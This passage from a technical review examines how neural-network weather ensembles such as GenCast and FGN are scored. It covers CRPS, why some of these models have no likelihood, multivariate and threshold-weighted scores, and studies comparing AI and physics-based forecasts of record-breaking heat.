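Some neural networks replace the whole weather model, not just parts of a conventional solver as in the previous section's climate models. Since 2023, several have forecast global weather more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble, the leading physics-based system. Their developers judge them mainly by CRPS, the error and spread of the ensemble, and the realism of the forecast maps. They rarely report held-out likelihood, which does not exist for some of these models.

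### Two ways to generate an ensemble

These models forecast in steps of 6 or 12 hours. At each step, the network takes the recent global weather and some random numbers and produces one possible state of the atmosphere at the end of the step. That state becomes the input for the next step. Running the forecast again with new random numbers gives another ensemble member.

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, built a diffusion model. It starts each 12-hour step with a global map of pure noise and refines it repeatedly, guided by the two preceding weather states, until it becomes a plausible change in the weather. To train such a network, researchers add noise to recorded maps and have the network recover the originals. In the version described by Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, the noisy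 map is $X_t=(1-t)X+t\varepsilon$, where $X$ is the true map, $\varepsilon$ is normal noise and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network $D$ minimises the average of

$$\|X-D(c,X_t,t)\|^2,$$

where $c$ is the preceding weather. Under squared error, the best output is the average of all the clean maps that could lie behind the noisy one, which is blurred when the noise is strong. Getting a sharp map takes many passes through the network, each removing a little of the noise.

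Other developers feed random numbers to a network that produces a finished map in one pass, and train it on CRPS. For each training example the network generates $M$ members $x_1,\dots,x_M$, and at each grid point, with outcome $y$, it is scored by

$$\frac1M\sum_j|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|.$$

This is the "fair" CRPS, whose expected value does not depend on the number of members. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, used only two members to train FGN, the Google DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2. With two members, the score is zero if they fall on opposite sides of the outcome, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. Making the forecast very wide doesn't help, because the network draws the members independently, and at least half the time both land on the same side.

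If one of the two members matches the outcome exactly, the formula gives no penalty, however far off the other member is. The low-precision arithmetic used in training makes such exact matches more likely. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) fixes this in ECMWF's AI ensemble by mixing 95 per cent fair CRPS with 5 per cent ordinary CRPS. If one member is exact and the other is 20 °C off, the penalty is then 0.25 °C.

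The choice between diffusion and CRPS may matter less than it seems. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) trained the same basic design, ATLAS, with both methods and a third related to diffusion, and reported state-of-the-art results from all three. Park and colleagues combined diffusion and CRPS. They noticed that CRPS-trained networks overfit when forecasting several days ahead in a single step, so they gave the network noisy versions of the future map as extra training exercises. For an FGN-type network, this lowered the CRPS by 0.7 per cent at 12 hours and 9 per cent at three days.

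### Forecasts without a density

FGN's map contains 84 variables at about a million grid points, or 87 million numbers. All the randomness in one six-hour step comes from 32 random numbers, which adjust every layer of the network in the same way all over the globe.

Suppose a network forecasts the temperature at two stations from a single standard normal number $z$, with $18+2z$ at the coast and $15+3z$ inland. Each station's forecast is an ordinary normal distribution and may be perfect on its own, but the joint forecast allows only pairs of temperatures that lie on a line. If the coast is at 20 °C, then $z=1$ and the inland station must be at exactly 18 °C. If the inland thermometer reads 18.1 °C instead, the joint forecast gave that pair of temperatures zero density, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity.

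FGN has the same problem, with 32 random numbers for 87 million outputs. From a given starting state, one network can reach only a 32-dimensional surface, which has no volume in a space of 87 million dimensions. The full system uses four separately trained networks and so has four such surfaces. A 15-day forecast has 60 steps and draws 1,920 random numbers, which is still far too few. Practically every real atmospheric state would therefore have a log-likelihood of minus infinity, however good the forecasts.

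ECMWF's network draws separate random numbers at each point of an internal grid, so its output can vary in many more ways. The finer of its two versions still appears to have no density for a single step, judging by a count of its dimensions. That version outputs 87 fields at 542,080 points, or 47.2 million numbers. The noise enters in the middle of the network, which holds 1,024 numbers at each of 40,320 points, or 41.3 million. The output therefore can't vary in more than 41.3 million dimensions, which is fewer than the 47.2 million a density would require.

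One could add a little Gaussian noise to every output, as Parthipan and colleagues did with the generator for Lorenz 96, but the log-likelihood would depend heavily on the width of the noise. If that width were half the typical distance between the observed values and the nearest map that FGN can produce, the log-likelihood would be about 0.81 nats per value lower than if the width equalled that distance, or 70 million nats lower for the whole map.

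FGN's forecast for one variable at one place can have a density, and so in principle can its one-step forecast for any 32 quantities together, such as the average temperatures of 32 countries. Its one-step forecast for more than 32 quantities together has no density, and this includes its forecast for the whole map.

### What diffusion models and other designs allow

GenCast draws as many random numbers as there are values on its map, so its forecasts aren't confined to a lower-dimensional surface. Researchers could compute its likelihood with the differential equation described in the first section.

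Calculating GenCast's likelihood would probably take a manageable amount of computing. Price and colleagues report that a 15-day forecast takes 8 minutes on one of Google's AI chips, or 16 seconds for each of its 30 steps. Calculating likelihoods for a different diffusion model slowed Manshausen and colleagues' work elevenfold. At that rate, scoring one GenCast step would take about three minutes, and scoring all 730 steps of a test year would take 36 hours on one chip. Generating 50-member forecasts twice a day for the same year takes about 200 days of chip time. The comparison is rough, since the likelihood also needs derivatives that take up a lot of memory, but computing time alone doesn't seem to explain why nobody reports the likelihood.

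A more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only one 12-hour step at a time. By the chain rule, the one-step values add up to the log-likelihood of a whole weather record. They do not give the density of a ten-day forecast, which would require averaging over every possible course of the weather in between. The calculation therefore shows how well the model forecasts the next 12 hours from the true weather, but not whether it is good at day 10.

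ATLAS shows another obstacle to computing a likelihood. Its random part works on a one-degree grid with 4.9 million values, and a second, deterministic network fills in the detail to produce 78 million. The diffusion version can therefore have a density on the coarse grid but not on the fine one, where its log-likelihood would be minus infinity. Kossaifi and colleagues found that the second network's errors are about ten times smaller than the forecast errors, so users lose little accuracy.

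Normalising flows give exact likelihoods, but *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, describes the computation required by their invertible transformations as a fundamental challenge for high-dimensional forecasts. In *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting*, Frion, Drumetz and colleagues (2026) use a flow to convert the present state into variables that evolve by repeated multiplication with a fixed matrix. A normal distribution stays normal under such multiplication, so they can write down the density for any lead time directly. They tested the model on standard time series and satellite images, which are much smaller problems than global weather.

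Some models represent weather as discrete tokens, as language models do with text. A model that gives each token a probability has an exact likelihood, but only for the compressed tokens, not for the weather map. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) describes one such model, WeatherCraft. Fine-tuning it on the CRPS of forecasts one or two days ahead lowered its errors at every lead time from 1 to 15 days. A version of GenCast trained on the same data was still more accurate, but took 18 times as long to run.

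### A held-out likelihood for four-week forecasts

*Long-Range Distillation* is one of the few recent studies of global forecasts to use held-out likelihood, though only for its linear models. Yi and Seo's joint likelihoods, described in the first section, are for weather stations in one country. The models in *Long-Range Distillation* forecast the average temperature of a week centred four weeks ahead. The real record contains few independent examples at that range, so the researchers used an AI weather model to simulate about 15,000 years of weather and trained on about 11,000 of them.

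They compared linear models that kept different numbers of weather patterns and gave different weights to real and simulated data. To make the likelihoods comparable, they scored every model relative to climatology on the same 500 patterns, which account for 93 per cent of the variance in the held-out data. The best model trained on real data alone, as measured by mean squared error on the validation years, kept 50 patterns. The best model trained on both real and simulated data kept 350. Models that combined the two kinds of data and kept many patterns also scored better on likelihood, so the two measures broadly agreed.

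A few large-scale patterns dominate the squared error because they contain most of the variance. But each of the 500 patterns has a similar influence on the likelihood, so the likelihood depends mainly on whether the model has the right error covariance in the hundreds of small ones. That part of the model mattered little for CRPS. Forecasts built from the fitted covariance had about the same global CRPS as forecasts that borrowed the spread of past years, and the researchers used the borrowed spread, which was simpler, for their final results.

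The table gives the improvement in CRPS over climatology for real forecasts from 2018 to 2022. All the gains are small, and over land the gain was statistically significant only in the tropics.

| Forecast for week 4 | Land | Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's ensemble, bias-corrected | −0.7% | 10.9% |
| Linear model, real data only | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Linear model, real and simulated data | 2.5% | 7.4% |
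| Diffusion model, real and simulated data | −2.9% | 6.1% |

For the diffusion model, the study reports the training loss on held-out data, which is the squared error in recovering clean maps from noisy ones. With the right weight for each noise level, this loss is a bound on the negative log-likelihood. Whatever the weights, it takes far less computation than the likelihood itself. Both the held-out loss and the CRPS, the meteorologists' usual score, improved when the training data grew from 40 to 11,000 simulated years. The loss fell steadily, and the CRPS of the forecasts fell by 14 per cent.

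### Fitting a density to an ensemble

Anyone who has only the members of an ensemble can still compute a log score by fitting a distribution to them. The simplest choice for temperature is a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and variance. Even a perfect system then loses something, because a few members give only a rough estimate of the mean and spread. Suppose the $M$ members and the outcome all come from the same normal distribution, and the variance is calculated with the usual divisor $M-1$. The expected loss compared with the true distribution is

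$$\tfrac12\left[\psi\!\left(\tfrac{M-1}{2}\right)+\ln\tfrac{2}{M-1}\right]+\tfrac12\left[\left(1+\tfrac1M\right)\tfrac{M-1}{M-3}-1\right],$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The second bracket is the larger one. It reflects the occasions when the members happen to lie close together and the outcome misses them by many of their spreads.

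| Members | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (nats) | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With three members or fewer, the expected loss is infinite. With 10 members it is 0.15 nats, the same as the loss from forecasting the right mean with a spread 56 per cent too wide. A perfect 10-member system can therefore easily score worse than a mediocre 50-member one, so comparisons should use equal numbers of members. Replacing the normal distribution with a suitably widened Student's t distribution lowers the loss for 10 members to 0.10 nats, but hardly changes it for 50.

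The fitted score can detect a fault that a comparison of average spread with average error misses. Suppose the true uncertainty is 1 °C on half of all days and 3 °C on the rest. An ensemble with a constant spread of 2.24 °C, the root mean square of 1 and 3, passes that comparison exactly. But its log score is 0.26 nats worse than that of an ensemble whose spread matches the true uncertainty each day. Its CRPS is also 7 per cent worse, so CRPS would detect the fault too.

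A normal fit is a poor choice for rainfall, or for temperature when a front may or may not arrive. The usual alternative is to put a small normal distribution, called a kernel, around each member and average the kernels. The kernel width then has a large effect on the score. If the outcome lies 3 °C beyond the outermost member, the squared term lowers the log-likelihood by 18 nats with a kernel width of 0.5 °C and by 4.5 nats with a width of 1 °C. The outcome falls outside the range of a perfect 50-member ensemble about 4 per cent of the time, and of a 10-member one about 18 per cent of the time. The width should be chosen on validation data so that it isn't fitted to the test set.

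Neither method works for whole maps. A joint normal distribution fitted to 50 perfect members loses about 1 nat for 10 variables and 92 nats for 40. With 50 or more variables it has no density, because 50 members span at most 49 dimensions. This applies to conventional ensembles as much as to FGN. Kernels always give a density, but with many independent variables every member is far from the outcome, and the loss is close to 0.35 nats per variable even with the best kernel width. A perfect ensemble scored this way would look worse than climatology if the true forecast spread were more than 71 per cent of the climatological spread, as it often is after a week or two.

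### What the scorecards contain

Developers and weather centres therefore use measures they can calculate from the ensemble members alone. Each cell in a typical scorecard covers one combination of variable, height and lead time, and gives the percentage difference in CRPS between two systems, averaged over the globe and a test year.

| Model | Compared with | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast | ECMWF's ensemble, 2019 | Significantly better in 97.4% of 1,320 cells |
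| AIFS-CRPS | ECMWF's ensemble | Better for most variables and lead times |
| FourCastNet 3 | ECMWF's ensemble and GenCast, 2020 | Better than the ensemble, close to GenCast |
| FGN | GenCast, 2023 | Better in 99.9% of cells, by 6.5% on average |
| ATLAS | ECMWF's ensemble and GenCast, 2020 | Better than both for most variables |

*FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the model of the same name. That model and FGN each produce a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one chip. The RMSE of the ensemble mean usually agrees with CRPS, and FGN's RMSE is on average 5.8 per cent lower than GenCast's.

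The spread of GenCast's and FGN's ensembles is close to the error of their means, as it should be, and FGN's match is slightly better during the first week. FourCastNet 3 has a little too much spread on the first day and then too little, but the mismatch shrinks as lead time increases. These tests treat an analysis, a weather centre's best estimate of the weather at the time, as the truth. Price and colleagues warn that this favours ensembles that are too narrow at short lead times. At a lead time near zero, the best-scoring ensemble would have every member equal to the analysis and so would show no uncertainty about the present weather.

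Power spectra show how much a forecast map varies at each wavelength. A network trained on squared error blurs its maps as uncertainty grows, which lowers the RMSE but removes storms and fronts. Lang and colleagues found that wind maps from an earlier version of ECMWF's model, trained this way, had lost much of their small-scale detail by day 10. Ensemble members from the CRPS-trained version kept that detail. GenCast's spectra closely match those of the real maps even at 15 days. FGN's spectra mostly match too, but some variables vary too much at wavelengths near 100 km, and some humidity maps show a faint honeycomb pattern from the network's internal mesh.

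Spectra also revealed a more serious fault than honeycombs. During development, Alet and colleagues noticed from the average spectra for the validation year that one of their trained networks produced a number of unstable forecasts, so they trained a replacement from a different random seed.

For tropical cyclones, a program finds the storm centres in each ensemble member and measures how far the average predicted track is from the recorded one. Between 3 and 5.5 days ahead, FGN's tracks are about as accurate as GenCast's with one day less lead time. Part of the gain comes from FGN's six-hour steps, because the tracking program works better on them than on GenCast's 12-hour steps. An FGN version with 12-hour steps still predicted tracks more accurately than GenCast from two days ahead onwards.

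### Right at every point, wrong as a map

A CRPS averaged over grid points compares the forecast distribution with the outcome at each point separately, so it doesn't measure whether the values at different points belong together. Alet and colleagues give the extreme case of a separate model for every location, each with the best possible CRPS and its own independent random numbers. The average CRPS would then also be the best possible, even though each ensemble member would mix warm and cold points in patterns that no atmosphere could produce.

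The fault matters to anyone who needs a total or an average. Suppose a region has 100 grid points whose temperatures vary together, each with a spread of 1 °C. The regional average then also has a spread of 1 °C. A forecast with independent errors at each point would give that average a spread of only 0.1 °C, because the errors mostly cancel. At single points, its CRPS would be 0.56 °C, the same as the correct forecast's, but for the regional average its CRPS would be 0.75 °C instead of 0.56 °C.

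Price and colleagues tested for this by taking the average or the maximum of a variable over circles from 120 to 3,828 km across and computing the CRPS of these pooled values. GenCast scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 98 per cent of the tests. An ensemble made by disturbing the starting states of GraphCast, an AI model trained to make single forecasts, did so on only 24 per cent of the tests on averages and 7 per cent of those on maxima. Price and colleagues also added up the forecast output of neighbouring wind farms, and GenCast's CRPS for these totals was about 20 per cent better than that of ECMWF's ensemble during the first two days.

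FGN improved on GenCast's pooled CRPS by 8.7 per cent for averages and 7.5 per cent for maxima. It also did better on wind speed, which depends on two forecast variables. This is surprising, since its training score covered only single points. Alet and colleagues think the small number of random inputs explains it. The whole globe shares 32 random numbers, so the network can't vary each place independently, and the easiest way to get every point right may be to learn how the points vary together. If so, the bottleneck that leaves FGN without a density also makes its maps realistic. Alet and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck may be slightly too narrow, and that this causes the honeycombs.

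FourCastNet 3 gets its randomness from maps of noise with several length and time scales. Bonev and colleagues added a second term to its training score so that they would not have to rely on the network's design alone. This term breaks each forecast map into waves of different lengths and applies CRPS to the strength of each wave. An ensemble of patchworks would score badly on it, even if it were perfect at every point, because it would have far too much variation at short wavelengths.

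### Scores for whole maps and sequences

Pooling and spectra each test one feature of the joint distribution. A multivariate score tests the whole distribution at once. The best-known one for ensembles is the energy score, which has the same form as CRPS but measures distance between entire maps:

$$\mathbb E\|X-y\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|X-X'\|.$$

Here $y$ is the observed map, $X$ and $X'$ are independent ensemble members, and the bars denote the square root of the summed squared differences. The score is strictly proper, and it can be computed without a density, so it works for both FGN and GenCast.

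The energy score is much less sensitive to wrong correlations than likelihood is. For example, two temperatures might each have a spread of 1 °C and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. A forecast that gets both spreads right but treats the temperatures as independent has the same average CRPS as the correct forecast. Its energy score is 4 per cent worse, at 0.863 instead of 0.827. Its log-likelihood is 0.83 nats lower, so it gave the observed pairs less than half the density that the correct forecast would have given them. In a short test period, a 4 per cent difference in energy score could easily go unnoticed.

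*Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (Dodson and Dutta, 2025) proposes a score for how the weather develops over time. It treats a forecast as a path and describes it by its signature, a list of integrals along the path. The first entries are the net changes in each variable, and later ones depend on the order of events. For example, if pressure and temperature each drop by one unit, one after the other, the net changes are the same in either order. But the integral of the temperature change with respect to pressure is 0 if pressure drops first and 1 if temperature does.

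The score compares signatures as the energy score compares maps. It rewards members whose paths resemble the observed path, with a correction for how much the members' paths resemble each other. A signature does not depend on where a path starts or how fast it is followed, so Dodson and Dutta add a fixed starting point and a time coordinate to each path. They prove that the score is strictly proper with these additions, under mild conditions. A small network they trained with the score outperformed climatology on paths of up to 15 time steps.

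## Forecasts of record-breaking heat

The scorecards in the previous section average over a whole year, so they mostly reflect ordinary weather. Heat warnings matter most when the temperature breaks a local record, and an AI model has no local example of such heat to learn from. A 2025 study found that AI models forecast record heat worse than a physics-based model, but an October 2026 study found that they forecast it better.

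*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast from a physics-based model. A temperature counted as a heat record if it was above the highest ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, roughly the AI models' training period. The test years were 2018 and 2020, and there were 162,751 heat records over land in 2020 alone. The final version of the paper appeared in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

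Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower temperature RMSE than HRES at most lead times. On the heat records alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models also forecast too few records, and the shortfall grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' forecasts are implicitly capped near the most extreme values in the training data, and expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble.

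*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares the operational versions of GenCast and FGN with ECMWF's 50-member ensemble on forecasts of land temperature in 2022, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. It also includes a version of ECMWF's ensemble corrected with the standard regression for station forecasts, fitted here to each grid cell. The paper counts a temperature as a record if it exceeds the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for the same month and hour of the day, so an exceptionally warm night can count. It treats ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth.

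The first three columns of the table cover forecasts 72 hours ahead, and the last covers all lead times. The percentages in the first two columns are improvements over the raw ECMWF ensemble.

| Forecast | CRPS, all days | Brier score, records | Records observed per record forecast | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | 25% | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
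| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 14% | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | – | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |

FGN and GenCast predicted about as many records as occurred, while the raw ensemble predicted only two-thirds as many. Both AI models also beat the raw ensemble at every lead time and threshold. For temperatures in the top 1 per cent, their advantage shrank from about 30 per cent at 12 hours to between 14 and 18 per cent at 120 hours.

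### Why the conclusions differ

The AI models in the 2025 study issue a single value, which is close to the mean of the possible outcomes because developers usually train such models on squared error. Suppose that, given everything known today, tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with a mean of 36 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 38 °C. The chance of breaking the record is 16 per cent, but the mean is 36 °C, which is not a record. A model that always forecasts the mean will therefore predict too few records, even if its means are exactly right.

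The growing shortfall can also arise without any fault in the forecast. In this example, days above 38 °C average 39.05 °C, so the perfect mean forecast is on average 3.05 °C too low on those days. The average shortfall rises to 3.88 °C on days above 39 °C and 4.75 °C on days above 40 °C. The error grows almost linearly with the margin, as in the 2025 study, although nothing caps the forecast. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that this happens to any ideal mean forecast when the evaluator selects days by their outcome.

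These arguments do not explain why HRES had the lower RMSE. Wessel and colleagues suggest that a single physical simulation does better on records because it is not pulled towards the mean. But if HRES were a draw from the right distribution, its RMSE on the record days in the example would be 3.76 °C, worse than the mean forecast's 3.18 °C. In their data, HRES was above the ensemble mean on more than 80 per cent of records, whereas an ordinary ensemble member would be above it about half the time. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as its finer grid or its close relation to the analysis used as the truth.

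The results depend heavily on which dataset is treated as the truth. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice by scoring the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives the RMSE, in kelvin, of 48-hour forecasts for the same set of heat records, which were selected using ERA5.

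| Forecast | Error against ERA5 | Error against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES wins when forecasts are scored against ECMWF's analysis and loses when they are scored against ERA5. When each model is scored against its own reference, HRES wins by 0.87 to 1.42. The ranking reverses in the same way when all days are included. For wind records, however, HRES has the lowest RMSE whichever reference is used.

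This criticism does not apply to all of the 2025 study's evidence. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast fine-tuned on ECMWF's analyses, using those analyses as the truth for both, and HRES still did better. It also did better when they selected cases in which both models forecast a record, which avoids selecting by outcome. However, these tests compared single values and left out the probability of a record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used the same statistical method to turn the forecasts of all four models into distributions. The resulting AI forecasts were often more informative about extremes than those from HRES, although the method was fitted to the data used for the evaluation.

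The 2026 result also depends on the reference. In 2022, ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the raw ECMWF ensemble had a better Brier score for records than GenCast and FGN at 72 hours, but a worse one at 84 hours. Wessel and colleagues therefore scored the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 stations. Against these readings, FGN improved the Brier score for records by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84 hours, and GenCast improved it by 7 and 16 per cent. The station readings are better evidence than either analysis because no model had trained directly on them.

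Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same advantage in four AI ensembles, including FGN and a small version of GenCast. For heat records in 2022, scored against ERA5, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble on a version of CRPS restricted to temperatures above the record. The gains were 18 to 34 per cent two days ahead and 2 to 10 per cent ten days ahead. When scored against ECMWF's analysis instead, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than ECMWF's ensemble at the record threshold. Together the studies are good evidence that probabilistic AI models can forecast record heat at least as well as ECMWF's 2022 ensemble, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

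### The Dawid–Sebastiani score

None of these comparisons reports a likelihood by that name, but Wessel and colleagues do report one under another. The Dawid–Sebastiani score of an ensemble with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, when the outcome is $y$, is

$$\mathrm{DSS}=\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma^2.$$

Multiplying the log-likelihood of a normal distribution by −2 gives

$$-2\ln p(y)=\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma^2+\ln(2\pi).$$

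The Dawid–Sebastiani score is therefore twice the log score of a normal forecast with the ensemble's mean and variance, minus the constant $\ln(2\pi)=1.84$. The factor and the constant don't affect how forecasts rank. For the airport forecast in the first section, with mean 18 °C, spread 2 °C and outcome 21 °C, the score is 2.25 + 1.39 = 3.64. Halving this and adding 0.92, which is half the constant, gives the log score of 2.74 nats calculated there. Adding the scores of many grid cells, as the 2026 study does, is equivalent for ranking to using the log score of a joint normal forecast without correlations between cells.

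FGN came first on this score, GenCast and the corrected ECMWF ensemble were about level, and the raw ensemble came last. CRPS gives nearly the same order, but puts GenCast slightly ahead of the corrected ensemble. One possible reason for the tie is that GenCast's spread was somewhat too small when it forecast high uncertainty, which the log score penalizes more than CRPS does. The unequal ensemble sizes hardly matter, since the difference between 50 and 64 members changes the score by about 0.005 nats under the formula in the previous section.

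The agreement is limited evidence about likelihood in general, because the score uses only the mean and variance. Two forecasts that share these get the same score, even if one assigns ten times as much probability to a record. The study also reports the score only for all days together, so it does not show how likelihood would rank the models on records.

### Rare events in an average

An average over all days contains very little information about records because records are rare. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data for 2022, ERA5 temperatures broke a heat record in 5,129 of 4.8 million combinations of land grid cell and time, or about one in 940. Many of those cases came from the same few heatwaves.

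Suppose a weather station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a heat record each day. Forecaster A always gives that probability, forecaster B gives 1 in 10,000, and their forecasts are otherwise identical. B underestimates the risk tenfold, but its log score is worse than A's by an average of only 0.0014 nats per day. An error of less than 4 per cent in a forecaster's spread would worsen the score by as much. There is a 69 per cent chance that a year passes without a record, and in such a year B scores better by a total of 0.33 nats. If one record falls in the year, A scores better by 1.97 nats.

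Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) describe the general problem in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*. Replacing a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution with a much heavier-tailed one barely changes the expected score, but may enormously change the probabilities of the most extreme events. If $n\varepsilon$ is small, $n$ observations are not enough to distinguish the two forecasts. They point out that this limits any use of average scores, not only for extremes, but still consider such scores useful for events that appear in the data in reasonable numbers.

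One badly missed event can dominate a log score, as a few bad stretches did for the recurrent network in the Lorenz 96 tests. If the temperature is eight standard deviations above the mean of a normally distributed forecast, that one day worsens the year's total log score as much as issuing forecasts nearly 40 per cent too wide every day.

When London had its record heat on 19 July 2022, the temperature in ECMWF's analysis was higher than every member of the raw ECMWF ensemble had forecast at lead times of both 12 and 36 hours. A log score for that day would depend on the tail of the distribution fitted to the ensemble members.

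### Scoring only the record days

Scoring forecasts only on the days when a record fell rewards exaggeration. In the example with a true mean of 36 °C, suppose an honest forecaster issues the correct distribution every day, and an alarmist issues one with the same spread but a mean of 39 °C. On record days the alarmist has the lower RMSE, 0.89 °C compared with 3.18 °C, but over all days the honest forecaster has the lower RMSE, 2 °C compared with 3.61 °C.

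Switching to a proper score does not help, because selecting days by their outcome makes it improper. For the log score a short calculation shows what goes wrong. Let $q$ be the true density and $w(y)$ a weight that is 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. The expected weighted log-likelihood of a forecast $p$ is

$$\int w(y)\,q(y)\ln p(y)\,dy,$$

and by the KL inequality it is highest when $p$ is proportional to $w\,q$. The best strategy is therefore to declare every day that a record is certain. More generally, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues note that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper unless the weight is constant. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. A forecaster whom the public judges only after disasters has a reason to predict disaster constantly.

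This trap affects real comparisons too. In the 2026 study, the corrected ECMWF ensemble did about as well as the AI models on RMSE for record days and on the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member. But it forecast nearly 40 per cent more records than occurred, and did worse than the AI models on the proper scores. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the opposite pattern for FGN's two-day heat forecasts. FGN's CRPS on record days alone was 3 per cent worse than the ECMWF ensemble's, but its score for temperatures above the record, averaged over all days, was 21 per cent better.

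Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and reported measures besides the RMSE on records, including precision (the share of forecast records that occur) and recall (the share of actual records that a model forecasts). Together these account for false alarms and misses, but they still depend on which reference data define a record. When Van Velthoven and colleagues combined precision and recall into one score for two-day forecasts, HRES was best for heat records defined by ECMWF's analysis and worst for those defined by ERA5.

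### Threshold-weighted CRPS and censored likelihood

A proper remedy keeps every day but ignores differences between temperatures below a threshold $t$, such as the old record, which the evaluator chooses before the forecasts come in. The evaluator replaces every lower temperature with $t$ in both the forecast and the observation, then computes CRPS as usual. The result is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which also helped to train the station forecasts of wind speed for tail calibration. When no record is set, it penalizes any probability the forecast gave to temperatures above $t$, and when one is set, it penalizes a forecast that gave too little probability to temperatures as high as the one observed.

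A good average on this score can come from days when a record falls or from days when none does. In the two-day test, about 99 per cent of FGN's gain on heat records came from days without a record, so its gain came mainly from avoiding false alarms. For the other three AI ensembles, such days accounted for 54 to 58 per cent of the gain. Avoiding false alarms matters in forecasting rare events, but someone who wants to know how hot the next record will be needs to see the gains from the two kinds of day separately.

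Censored likelihood treats the log score in the same way. It uses the density if the outcome is above the threshold, and otherwise the total probability of staying below it:

$$\text{censored log score}=\begin{cases}-\ln p(y) & \text{if } y>t,\\ -\ln F(t) & \text{if } y\le t.\end{cases}$$

In the earlier example, with the threshold at 38 °C, the honest forecaster gives a probability of 84.1 per cent to temperatures up to 38 °C. The honest forecast therefore scores $-\ln 0.841=0.17$ nats (lower is better) on any day without a record, whether the temperature was 25 or 37 °C. The alarmist gives those temperatures only 30.9 per cent and scores 1.18 nats. If the temperature reaches 39 °C, the honest forecast scores 2.74 nats and the alarmist's scores 1.61. The alarmist's score is 1.13 nats better on that day but 1.00 nats worse on every day without a record, and days without a record are five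 times as common as days with one. The table gives the expected scores.

| Score | Honest forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, record days only (nats) | 2.87 | 1.71 |
| Log score, all days (nats) | 2.11 | 3.24 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, all days (°C) | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Censored log score, all days (nats) | 0.60 | 1.26 |

As with the ordinary log score, differences in the censored log score between models do not depend on the temperature unit, and the penalty for a record given almost no density has no upper limit. For an ensemble, the censored score also depends on the tail of the fitted distribution, whereas threshold-weighted CRPS can be computed from the ensemble members alone.

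### Telling forecasts apart with few extremes

When extremes are scarce, a score should extract as much information as possible from them. In *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025) proved that censored likelihood is the best choice for one kind of test. Suppose one of two known densities, $f_0$ or $f_1$, is exactly right above the threshold, and nothing is known about the distribution below it. The test sums the differences in censored log-likelihood between $f_1$ and $f_0$ over the record and rejects $f_0$ in favor of $f_1$ if the total is large enough. No other test with the same rate of false rejections of $f_0$ is more likely to detect that $f_1$ is true.

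The likelihood of the outcome given that it is above the threshold does not have this property. It divides the density by the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold, and leaves out days when the threshold is not exceeded. A forecast that gives a record a 50 per cent chance can score the same as one that gives it a 1 per cent chance, if both have the same shape above the threshold.

In practice both forecasts are wrong, and researchers test whether they are equally good. No test is generally the most powerful for that question, so de Punder and colleagues ran simulations. They found that tests with censored scores generally had more power than tests with conditional scores. They also compared the two approaches on financial, inflation and temperature data.

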